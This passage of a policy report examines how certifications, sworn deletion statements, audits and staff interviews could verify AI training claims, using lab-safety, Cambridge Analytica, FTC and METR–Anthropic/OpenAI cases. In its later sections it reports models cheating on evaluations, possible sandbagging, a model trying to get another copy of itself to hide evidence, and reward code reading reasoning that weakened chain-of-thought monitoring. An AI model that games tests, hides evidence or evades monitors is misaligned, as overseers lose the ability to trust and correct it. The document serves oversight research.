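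The CDC then returned and checked the clinical records. Several workers from another laboratory had raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university hadn't reported those either. The university argued that some of these workers had been exposed elsewhere, one of them in a clinical laboratory in China, but the CDC disagreed. The university later decided to count an exposure only once the worker had symptoms, and stopped reporting raised antibodies on their own. Under that definition, it could have certified "no exposures" while its own blood tests suggested several.

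The CDC also found that the university had never had permission for the airborne *Brucella* experiments. It suspended all the university's work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million fine in 2008, as CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports.

A signature from the university's biosafety officer would have been doubtful evidence of compliance. He told GAO that he had no training in biosafety and hadn't known his duties as deputy to the official responsible for the pathogens. He also supplied a report on the *Brucella* case that was dated June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university never explained the discrepancy. A reviewer of AI training who receives an internal audit should check when the file was created as well as the date on the first page.

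Members of Congress asked why a watchdog group had found the infection when the CDC's inspectors hadn't. A GAO official replied that inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting, according to CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. Public records laws generally don't cover a private AI company's files, so an outside group couldn't use them to expose a training breach. The reviewer would have to make access to the records a condition of approval.

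### The May 2025 order and the policy that followed

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 on biological research brought certification and the False Claims Act together. It concerns dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Section 7 of the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) requires agencies to put four terms into every life-science grant or contract:

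- The recipient agrees that compliance with the order is material to the government's decision to pay, for the purposes of the False Claims Act.
- The recipient certifies that it doesn't run, take part in or fund dangerous gain-of-function research, or certain risky research abroad, in breach of the order.
- The government may treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the researcher's employer.
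- A violator may lose its current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The first term is meant to settle in advance whether compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, the question that decides many False Claims Act cases. It may not fully succeed, because the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that labeling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. The second term seems to cover everything the recipient does, not only the work that the grant pays for. A certification that broad would also cover forbidden AI training that a developer had moved outside the approved run.

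The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a detailed policy. The office missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and approved the policy on 20 July 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy requires researchers and institutions to certify the materials they give the government "under penalty of law". It also creates a government-wide review body and an audit process, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. The government could therefore check what people had signed.

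The policy's weak point is its vague wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says scientists criticize the policy for describing risks and benefits too broadly for researchers to tell in advance whether an experiment breaks the rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It gave agencies 120 days, until November 2026, to publish detailed guidance. Forty projects that the government had paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, were still on hold in September.

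Vague terms weaken a certification because they let an honest signer and an honest critic reach opposite conclusions. However, in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the False Claims Act judges a defendant's knowledge by what the defendant actually believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed. A laboratory that privately thought an experiment was forbidden couldn't later defend itself by pointing out that the rule was ambiguous. Internal emails would be the best evidence of what it thought, and insiders are most likely to have them.

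### Where a signature would have helped

| Failure | Likely effect of a signature | Records that settled the matter, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP's false score | The company had already certified a score, which gave its head of security something to contradict | The consultant's assessment |
| EcoHealth's missing access clause | Good chance of preventing it, if EcoHealth had to certify the clause before sending money to Wuhan | The agreement itself |
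| EcoHealth's late report | Some, if NIH had refused to renew the grant without a signed report | NIH's own system logs |
| The possible breach of the growth limit | Little, because EcoHealth relied on its partner's word | The Wuhan notebooks |
| Texas A&M's unreported infection | Some, because officials would have had to lie in writing | The diagnosis and the university's files |
| Texas A&M's unreported antibody results | Little, while the university could choose its own definition of exposure | The workers' clinical records |

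A signature would have helped most with duties that the signer controlled and could check in their own files. The Wuhan agreement is the clearest example, because anyone at EcoHealth could have read it and seen that the clause was missing. The developer could certify that its contracts with data suppliers, cloud companies and outside testers give the reviewer access to their records, and the reviewer could read those contracts before approving the example run.

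## Signed promises that data and models were deleted

A developer can't show a reviewer that a file no longer exists anywhere. Facebook faced this problem in December 2015, when it told an academic and a political consultancy to delete data about tens of millions of its users. Both later signed certificates of deletion, and Facebook accepted them without inspecting anyone's computers.

### What Facebook asked for

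In 2014 Facebook still let outside apps collect data about their users and those users' friends, but it banned developers from selling the data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built such an app. That June his company agreed to supply personality scores to SCL Elections, which did business as Cambridge Analytica and wanted to target American voters with political ads.

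The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described the method in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). At least 250,000 Americans answered a personality survey for a few dollars each. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict personality from the Facebook pages they had liked, then applied it to tens of millions of their friends, who had never taken the survey. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on about 30 million Americans. In 2015 Kogan also gave it the algorithm's training data.

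The Guardian reported the arrangement on 11 December 2015, and a Facebook employee contacted both parties to it the same day. The SEC (2019), which later sued Facebook for misleading its investors, described the assurances that followed.

| Date | What Facebook heard | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 and soon after | Kogan had passed on only personality scores, and Cambridge Analytica had deleted what it received | Kogan had also passed on names, birthdays, locations and likes, and Cambridge Analytica still had data to delete in April 2017 |
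| June 2016 | Kogan admitted passing on that data, and certified that he had deleted everything his app collected | Other people or organisations still had the data, or models based on it |
| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, certified that the data had been "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage" | Staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked, and some models may have survived |

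Facebook collected certificates from other recipients too. It told a Senate committee in its *Questions for the Record* (2018) that the signers had declared that they had destroyed all the data and anything derived from it. One recipient was a company owned by Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Wylie told the Guardian that he only had to tick a box, sign the form and send it back.

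The certificates did produce one useful admission. Kogan first acknowledged passing on the underlying data in a certificate attached to a legal settlement, and Cambridge Analytica did the same ten months later. The admissions showed Facebook that both had misled it in December 2015, but it still took their word that the data had been deleted.

Facebook had other reasons for doubt. Its political advertising staff had called Cambridge Analytica "sketchy (to say the least)", and in autumn 2016 some of them knew that the firm was naming advertising audiences after personality traits. The firm could have used other data to do that, but Facebook could easily have asked where the traits came from.

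### How Wylie and the press exposed it

Wylie had helped set up the arrangement with Kogan. On 17 March 2018 the Guardian and the New York Times published his account, and the Times said its reporters had seen some of the raw data. Facebook had suspended Cambridge Analytica the day before, saying it had received reports that not all the data had been deleted. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Wylie as one of the first technology whistleblowers to risk a lawsuit for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and credits him with prompting several federal inquiries.

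Wylie had left Cambridge Analytica in 2014, before anyone asked it to delete the data. He could explain how the company obtained the data, but he did not see what its staff erased in 2016 and 2017. The files that reporters saw were better evidence that copies had survived, although a surviving copy doesn't by itself show who kept it.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), demanded access to Cambridge Analytica's premises on 7 March 2018. The company suggested an on-site inspection instead, but the ICO rejected the offer, and its investigators entered with a warrant on the evening of 23 March. They seized servers that had been disconnected from the company's network. According to the ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes*, the kind of inspection the company suggested would have missed these servers.

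Investigators also found physically damaged servers at one location. The damage looks suspicious, but some of the equipment may just have been old, since the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) describes a chaotic company with passwords on Post-it notes.

### Whether the certificate was false

In a final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) used emails and interviews to reconstruct how the data was deleted. Company staff searched the servers for it by keyword in early 2016. Around the time Nix signed in April 2017, they ran scripts that removed more of it from linked databases and backups, including a database called "kogan_import". The company's earlier assurance had therefore been wrong for more than a year.

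It is less clear that Nix's certificate was false. Employees told investigators that models built from the Facebook data may have survived. If they did, the certificate was false as Facebook understood it, because Facebook took it to cover everything derived from the data. Investigators also found data in private Gmail accounts and at other organisations, but copies held elsewhere don't contradict a statement about the company's own storage. In 2018 the ICO said only that such copies potentially called the certificates into question.

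Nobody appears to have been punished for the certificate itself. SCL Elections paid an £18,000 fine for ignoring an order about a professor's request for his own data. Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running companies because his firm had offered clients unethical services. Facebook, which had relied on the signatures, paid £500,000 to the ICO for failing to protect its users' data. It also paid $100 million to settle the SEC case, because it had described data misuse as only a possibility after learning that it had happened.

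The ICO also found that parts of the popular story were wrong. Kogan's data covered American voters, so Cambridge Analytica could not have used it in the Brexit referendum, and the company's role in that campaign never went beyond early enquiries. The company used mostly standard software, and its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data. It also seems to have exaggerated when it claimed to hold 5,000 facts about each of 230 million Americans. The regulator suspected that the data played some part in the 2016 presidential election but couldn't link it to a particular campaign. Wylie was right about the collection and transfer of the data, which is what would matter to a reviewer.

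After reviewing 700 terabytes of material, the ICO still had to ask the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies.

### Deleting models under penalty of perjury

The FTC's final order against Cambridge Analytica in 2019 covered both the Facebook data and the algorithms made from it. But the company was bankrupt and, as the FTC noted, never answered the complaint. In 2021 the FTC first tried such an order against a company that was still selling its models, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people had deactivated their accounts.

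The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any models "developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users. For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement "sworn under penalty of perjury". Knowingly lying in that statement could lead to prison, whereas a false certificate to Facebook might have led to a lawsuit.

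Requiring Everalbum to delete its models meant the company had much more to lose by obeying the order. In a statement quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra said that earlier orders had let companies keep algorithms built from improperly obtained data, and called the change "an important course correction". The requirement also gave a dishonest company more reason to lie, since a model is usually worth more than the photos used to train it.

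The order lets the FTC check the company's word for 20 years. The agency can demand further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice, and can interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk. Managers whose work relates to the order must receive a copy and sign for it. A manager who later came across an old model would therefore know that it shouldn't exist, but an engineer with a copy of the model on a laptop might never have seen the order.

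World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* reports that the FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report after a privacy group requested it. The company, by then called Paravision, filed the report in May 2022 with its chief executive's declaration under penalty of perjury. In the report's only sentence on deletion, the company confirms that it had sent the required statements on time. The public version contains no deletion logs or outside check. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company had said it deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final, so an inspector arriving afterwards could not have observed the deletion.

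Paravision also declared that it had not used data from the Ever app to train the products it was selling. That claim is easier to check than the deletion, because the company should have records of the data it did use.

The FTC has since ordered other companies to delete models, including Weight Watchers in 2022, over an app for children, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid also had to tell outside firms to delete what they had built from its customers' images. In January 2025 the agency finalised an order requiring the location-data broker Gravy Analytics to delete old location data and products made from it, with some exceptions.

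No well-known case has centered on a false sworn statement about complying with an order to delete data or models. The companies may have told the truth, or they may have made false statements that nobody can check.

An unsworn promise to the ICO turned out to be wrong. In November 2010 Google signed an undertaking to delete private data that its Street View cars had collected from British Wi-Fi networks. In July 2012 it told the regulator that a physical check of thousands of disks had found some of the data still there. Google could have found this data by checking the disks before it signed.

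### Why a clean search proves little

Copying a file doesn't change the original, and if the copy is on a disconnected drive, an inspector won't find it on the machines they examine. A log might record the copying, but only if the system kept such logs and nobody erased them. The file can also be small compared with what a company stores. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model in the example run would take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and is less than 0.3 percent of what the ICO had to search.

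An inspector who searches 95 percent of the company's storage has a 95 percent chance of finding a copy left somewhere at random, but someone who is hiding a copy will put it in the other 5 percent. Random checks work better on training steps, as in Liu and Sharma's system, because the trainer has to record every step before learning which ones the verifier will re-run. There is no comparable record of every place where a company might keep a file.

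Insiders are also less likely to help. Staff on every shift would notice a skipped pause, but one person can keep a copy of the data or model without telling anyone. A sworn statement would still be useful because, as with MORSECORP's false score, evidence found later could contradict it, in this case a surviving copy.

Most of the breaches in the example run leave more evidence than a hidden copy does, such as electricity bills for an overrun or logs of what the reward code read. The developer could delete those logs, but missing records that the plan required would be a reason to investigate. Training on virology papers is more like keeping a hidden copy, because the developer could remove the papers from the stored data afterward, and the trained model might show no sign of them.

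Deletion would also matter if the reviewer found a breach. Suppose virology papers got into pretraining, and the developer promised to delete the model and train a new one from scratch. The reviewer couldn't confirm the deletion but could check the retraining. Repeating the pretraining would occupy the 100,000 chips for about 139 days and cost roughly $670 million, so a developer that had only renamed the old model would have no matching electricity use or invoices. This check is weaker for a breach in the final stages of training, because they used at most 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the same cluster could repeat them in about six days.

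The reviewer could also keep the old model's embedding table and compare it with those of the developer's later models, using the test that Zhang applied to Huawei's Pangu. This should catch a developer that kept training the old weights, but not one that trained a new model on the old one's outputs or kept a copy without releasing it.

A reviewer who finds a breach should take fingerprints of the data and copy the embedding table before telling the developer to delete anything, because the stored data and checkpoints are also the main evidence of what went wrong. The Everalbum order similarly let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, provided that it described what it kept and later swore that it had deleted it.

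## What AI developers now sign or assert about training

California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. SB 1047 would have made AI executives certify that their companies had followed safety rules, much as Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives certify accounts. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, so it would have applied to the example run, which cost about $700 million.

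### The perjury clause in SB 1047

According to the California Legislature's official summary, an early draft of the bill would have had developers submit an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The summary noted that the bill would expand the crime of perjury, but didn't say that this certification would be made under penalty of perjury. A later draft described "an annual certification under penalty of perjury". A developer that wanted an exemption for a model it considered harmless would also have had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

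Technology companies attacked the clause. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, warned that if a criminal used a model to write one innocent-looking email for a phishing attack, the state might investigate the model's developer for perjury. It compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. It noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California and predicted that developers would leave the state. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the meaning of perjury as one of four subjects on which opponents made false claims.

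Brookings is right about the Mustang argument, because perjury depends on what the officer believed when signing, and a later crime by a user wouldn't change that. But the certification did have a problem, because the drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a disaster, so an officer would have been swearing partly to a prediction. California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true as one the speaker knows to be false. A sincere belief is still a defence, but a careful lawyer would have told an officer not to sign without a thorough investigation, which might have been a good result.

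An Assembly committee proposed dropping the exemption and adding outside audits starting in 2028, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Then, in August 2024, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty after advice from industry, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Brookings says that some of the changes to the bill responded to opposition based on misconceptions.

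The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General and moved the start of yearly independent audits to 2026. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign, and the statement had to describe how the signer had verified compliance and what materials they had read. This was a better safeguard against honest mistakes than the perjury clause, because an officer who had checked nothing would have had to say so.

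SB 1047 would also have given the officer specific commitments to certify. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it, and then follow it. If the example developer had put its two pauses in that protocol, a signed statement of compliance would have come close to certifying that they took place. The perjury clause had already been removed when Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

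### What the newer laws require

SB 53 forbids some false statements about risk but doesn't require an executive's signature. Late changes to the bill removed risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public view. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. An engineer who could spot an error in a summary might therefore never see it.

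New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has opened registration for these developers. The duties fall on the company, and the act doesn't appear to require a named executive to vouch for how a model was trained.

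Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It doesn't seem to require an executive to certify compliance either, but an outside auditor will have to report on it. The auditor's report will probably be more useful to a reviewer than an executive's signature, provided the auditor can examine training records and not just company policies. The auditor will check compliance with the company's published framework, so a limit that appears only in the plan for one training run could fall outside the audit.

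The European Union's AI Act is stricter about false information. The European Commission can demand the training documents that the act requires developers to keep, and can ask further questions. Someone with legal authority to represent the company must answer, though not under oath, and the company remains responsible if a lawyer answers for it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

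Negligence is enough for such a fine. If the example developer understated its computing by 10 percent because nobody had counted the abandoned attempts, showing that it believed the total would not be a sufficient defense. With a turnover of $20 billion, it could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The European rule still doesn't suit some of the example terms, because a developer's general description of its data and methods could be accurate without mentioning virology papers or reward code. The Commission would have to ask about those specifically.

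### Anthropic's duties as a listed company

Anthropic took on further duties when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement signed by its chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer and a majority of its directors. Section 11 of the act lets buyers of those shares sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but the signers can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed what they signed.

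That defence encourages the kind of checking a reviewer would want, and the same incentive applies to opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law but has never consulted a lawyer. A developer that wrote "we believe our reward code never reads the model's reasoning" when nobody had checked the code would be in much the same position.

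Under section 11, buyers can recover only their losses, measured from the price they paid or the offer price, whichever was lower. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and Fortune reported that they were about 45 percent higher on 4 December. While the price stays there, the company would owe buyers nothing under section 11 for a false statement about training.

Sarbanes-Oxley certifications come later than the registration statement because they accompany periodic reports. If Anthropic's financial year is the calendar year, its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. A newly listed company doesn't have to publish an assessment of its financial controls until its second annual report, so the officers' first certifications will be based on less testing than later ones.

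How far these laws apply to a claim about training depends mostly on where the company makes it. Suppose the example developer were publicly listed and falsely wrote that its training run had followed the approved plan.

| Where the claim appears | Main legal risk if it is false | Effect of an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Suits under section 11 | The company is still liable, but signers who investigated are not |
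| Annual or quarterly report | Officer certifications and the securities fraud rules | Usually a defence, unless someone was reckless |
| System card or blog post | The securities fraud rules, if investors relied on the claim | Usually a defence, unless someone was reckless |
| Private answer to a reviewer | Usually none under securities law | Not relevant |

In every case the claim has to matter to a reasonable investor. A ten percent compute overrun on the example run would cost about $70 million, which is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Reasoning text in a reward log would probably matter even less. Either could matter if the breach gave the government grounds to block the company's main product. Vague claims, such as a commitment to responsible training, are usually too general to sue over.

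The listing probably helps engineers more than it helps reviewers directly. Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees who report fraud on shareholders, now covers Anthropic's staff, whether they report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, a group that SB 53 leaves out. Employees could already report securities fraud at a private company to the SEC, so the main gain is protection for those who tell a manager first. But Sarbanes-Oxley protects an engineer who reports a skipped pause only if the engineer reasonably believes that investors are being deceived about it. An engineer who thinks only that the pause mattered for safety would have to rely on SB 53.

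### OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist

Developers make some of the most specific claims about training privately to outside evaluators, rather than in these legal documents. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. A capable model might deliberately do badly on such a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that this was unlikely, and also found many instances of cheating by the model.

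Checking a model's reasoning for incriminating thoughts works only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. METR couldn't see the training, so it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of statements about the model and its training. METR reports that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading.

The checklist was an improvement on public documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes "rigorous filtering" of training data and "advanced data filtering processes". An insider could contradict the checklist's more specific statements much more easily, but only if they could read them. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that the public version of the evaluation left out the checklist's exact language and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. An OpenAI engineer who knew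 that one of the answers was wrong might have had no way of knowing that it had been given. OpenAI could easily have fixed that by showing the answers to the staff who had trained the model.

The answers were also unsworn, though OpenAI had reason to be truthful because it wanted METR's future cooperation and good opinion.

OpenAI gave METR updated answers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

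METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR reasoned that a company that finds and reports such incidents would probably notice worse ones. This inference is sensible and applies to people's evidence in general, because a developer that volunteers its failures is more believable when it reports none. But METR added that confirming whether models were simply getting better at avoiding detection would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

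### METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November, with very different access each time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

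The internal version contained examples that the public version left out, and these made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true.

For the second review, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, conducted around fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as an early warning if AI doing the research doubles the pace of progress.

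In August, the public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

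Like the *Bronston* answer, "not yet by a factor of 2" is defensible word by word but likely to leave a false impression, though Anthropic may well have meant it sincerely. METR could judge the wording only because it had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

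METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended registration statement that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review prompted the change. Nobody had to sign the August report for investors, but Anthropic's officers and directors signed the document containing the November statement, and buyers of its shares could sue over it.

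### What redaction did to METR's findings

The wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check little of the reasoning. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

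METR had negotiated one safeguard, the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence was withheld, but they have to take METR's word for what it contains. According to Brinsa, METR said readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

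Redaction in this form replaces technical evidence with METR's attestation, so no third party can find METR's mistakes. The attestation is still better than the company's own, because METR took no payment and criticised Anthropic in public. Brinsa notes that the main conclusion was the view of most of METR's team, but not all of it.

A government reviewer need not accept the same terms. The reviewer of the example run could read everything in confidence and redact only the public version. Redaction would harm the review only if the developer decided what the reviewer could read. METR's experience suggests a minimum requirement for that case too. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a smaller pilot study of four companies earlier in the year, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reviewer who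 can't get a statement like that from an evaluator should give the evaluation much less weight.

### Reasoning in the reward code

The developers' assurances so far could have been wrong without anyone lying, and one type of assurance was wrong repeatedly. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that reward code had received the reasoning in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The company was unsure how much this had changed the model, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping secrets.

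In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave new estimates for several models. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes them and notes that they are lower bounds. They count only episodes that the company trained on, which may explain why the figure for Mythos Preview fell from 8 to 5.1 percent. The last two columns below show how well a simple check would have worked, in which someone who knew what to look for read randomly chosen reward inputs.

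| Model | Episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random inputs reveal it | Inputs needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,110 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |

According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes the exposure made it substantially harder for people to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task while a monitor watches. The company also admitted that it found more sources of the leak after believing it had removed almost all of them.

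OpenAI had the same problem. Before this became public, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system that automatically searches for the fault and ran it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says the company found that grader models had been able to read the reasoning during some reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had a policy against this and seems to have believed it was complying.

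### What a certifying officer would have known

Suppose an Anthropic officer had certified in early 2026 that no reward for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on its written reasoning. The officer would probably have asked whether anyone had reviewed the training environments, and the true answer would have been yes. Anthropic says it evaluates environments before training, and this caught many faults in the case of Mythos Preview. But the process looked for tasks the model could cheat at and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. Anthropic's description does not suggest that it also checked whether reward code could read the reasoning, and the company had not measured how effective the process was.

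An officer who asked only whether a control existed would therefore have missed the fault. To find it, they would have had to ask what text the reward code received and who had looked at it. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks. The estimate's author calls it wild speculation, and the August figures suggest that it was somewhat optimistic for Opus 4.6, since a reader of 100 inputs would more likely than not have missed the leak.

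Each discovery made ignorance harder to excuse. Redwood Research points out that the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. METR helped clear up the confusion. Anthropic then found a small, separate error in Opus 4.6. By the time of the April disclosure, a reasonable officer would have known that this kind of fault kept occurring and that earlier assurances had been wrong. Someone who certified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without ordering a search of the reward inputs might have been sincere, but their belief would hardly have been reasonable.

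Anthropic's August report also describes an error that an officer would have known about. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, staff added data meant to teach the model to admit bad behaviour, but a bug made training reward the bad behaviour as well. The early model performed noticeably worse, staff found the cause, and the company restarted training from before the data went in. This bug visibly damaged the model's behaviour, whereas reward code that reads reasoning causes no crash and may even make the model look better behaved.

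A certification can cover a test and its result. Anthropic's new controls aim to keep exposure of reasoning below 0.1 percent, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If someone reads 3,000 randomly chosen reward inputs and finds no reasoning in any of them, the true rate is very likely below that level. An officer could honestly sign a statement that staff had done this, and a reviewer could repeat the test, but no officer could honestly claim to be certain that the rate was zero.

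The third term of the example plan, that no reward depends on the model's reasoning, is therefore too absolute to certify. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, a run of ten million episodes would expose the reasoning in up to 10,000 of them. The plan should specify a tolerance and how to measure it. It should also distinguish reward code that could read the reasoning from reward code whose score depended on it. Redwood Research suggests testing for dependence directly by changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checking whether the score changes. A computer can run that test on far more episodes than a person could read, which would help most with leaks as small as the one in Opus 4.6.

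## Proposals to interview AI staff and protect those who report

An officer who certifies a training run mostly repeats what subordinates have said. A reviewer can instead show those subordinates the developer's claims and ask whether they are true. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for treaties between rival governments, most fully in the July 2025 survey by Baker and colleagues. The survey describes six layers of verification, each meant to be able to check compliance by itself. Three are technical, and three depend on people: programmes for staff who want to report, interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

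### Office visits and private reading

Encryption protects a message on its way to a regulator, but it doesn't help an employee who has a camera above the desk or spyware on the laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to visit a building that the verifier controls. If only people with complaints went, the visit would identify them, so the developer would have to send relevant staff on a regular schedule. Every visit would last equally long, whether or not the visitor had anything to report. A visit could go like this:

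1. The developer loads its declarations onto a single computer. These could include the training code and an account of how it divided its computing power between projects.
2. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and checks it against what the developer has declared elsewhere.
3. The employee reads the parts about their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
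4. The employee tells the verifier in private whether the declarations match what they know. Both sides have agreed in advance what the verifier may ask.

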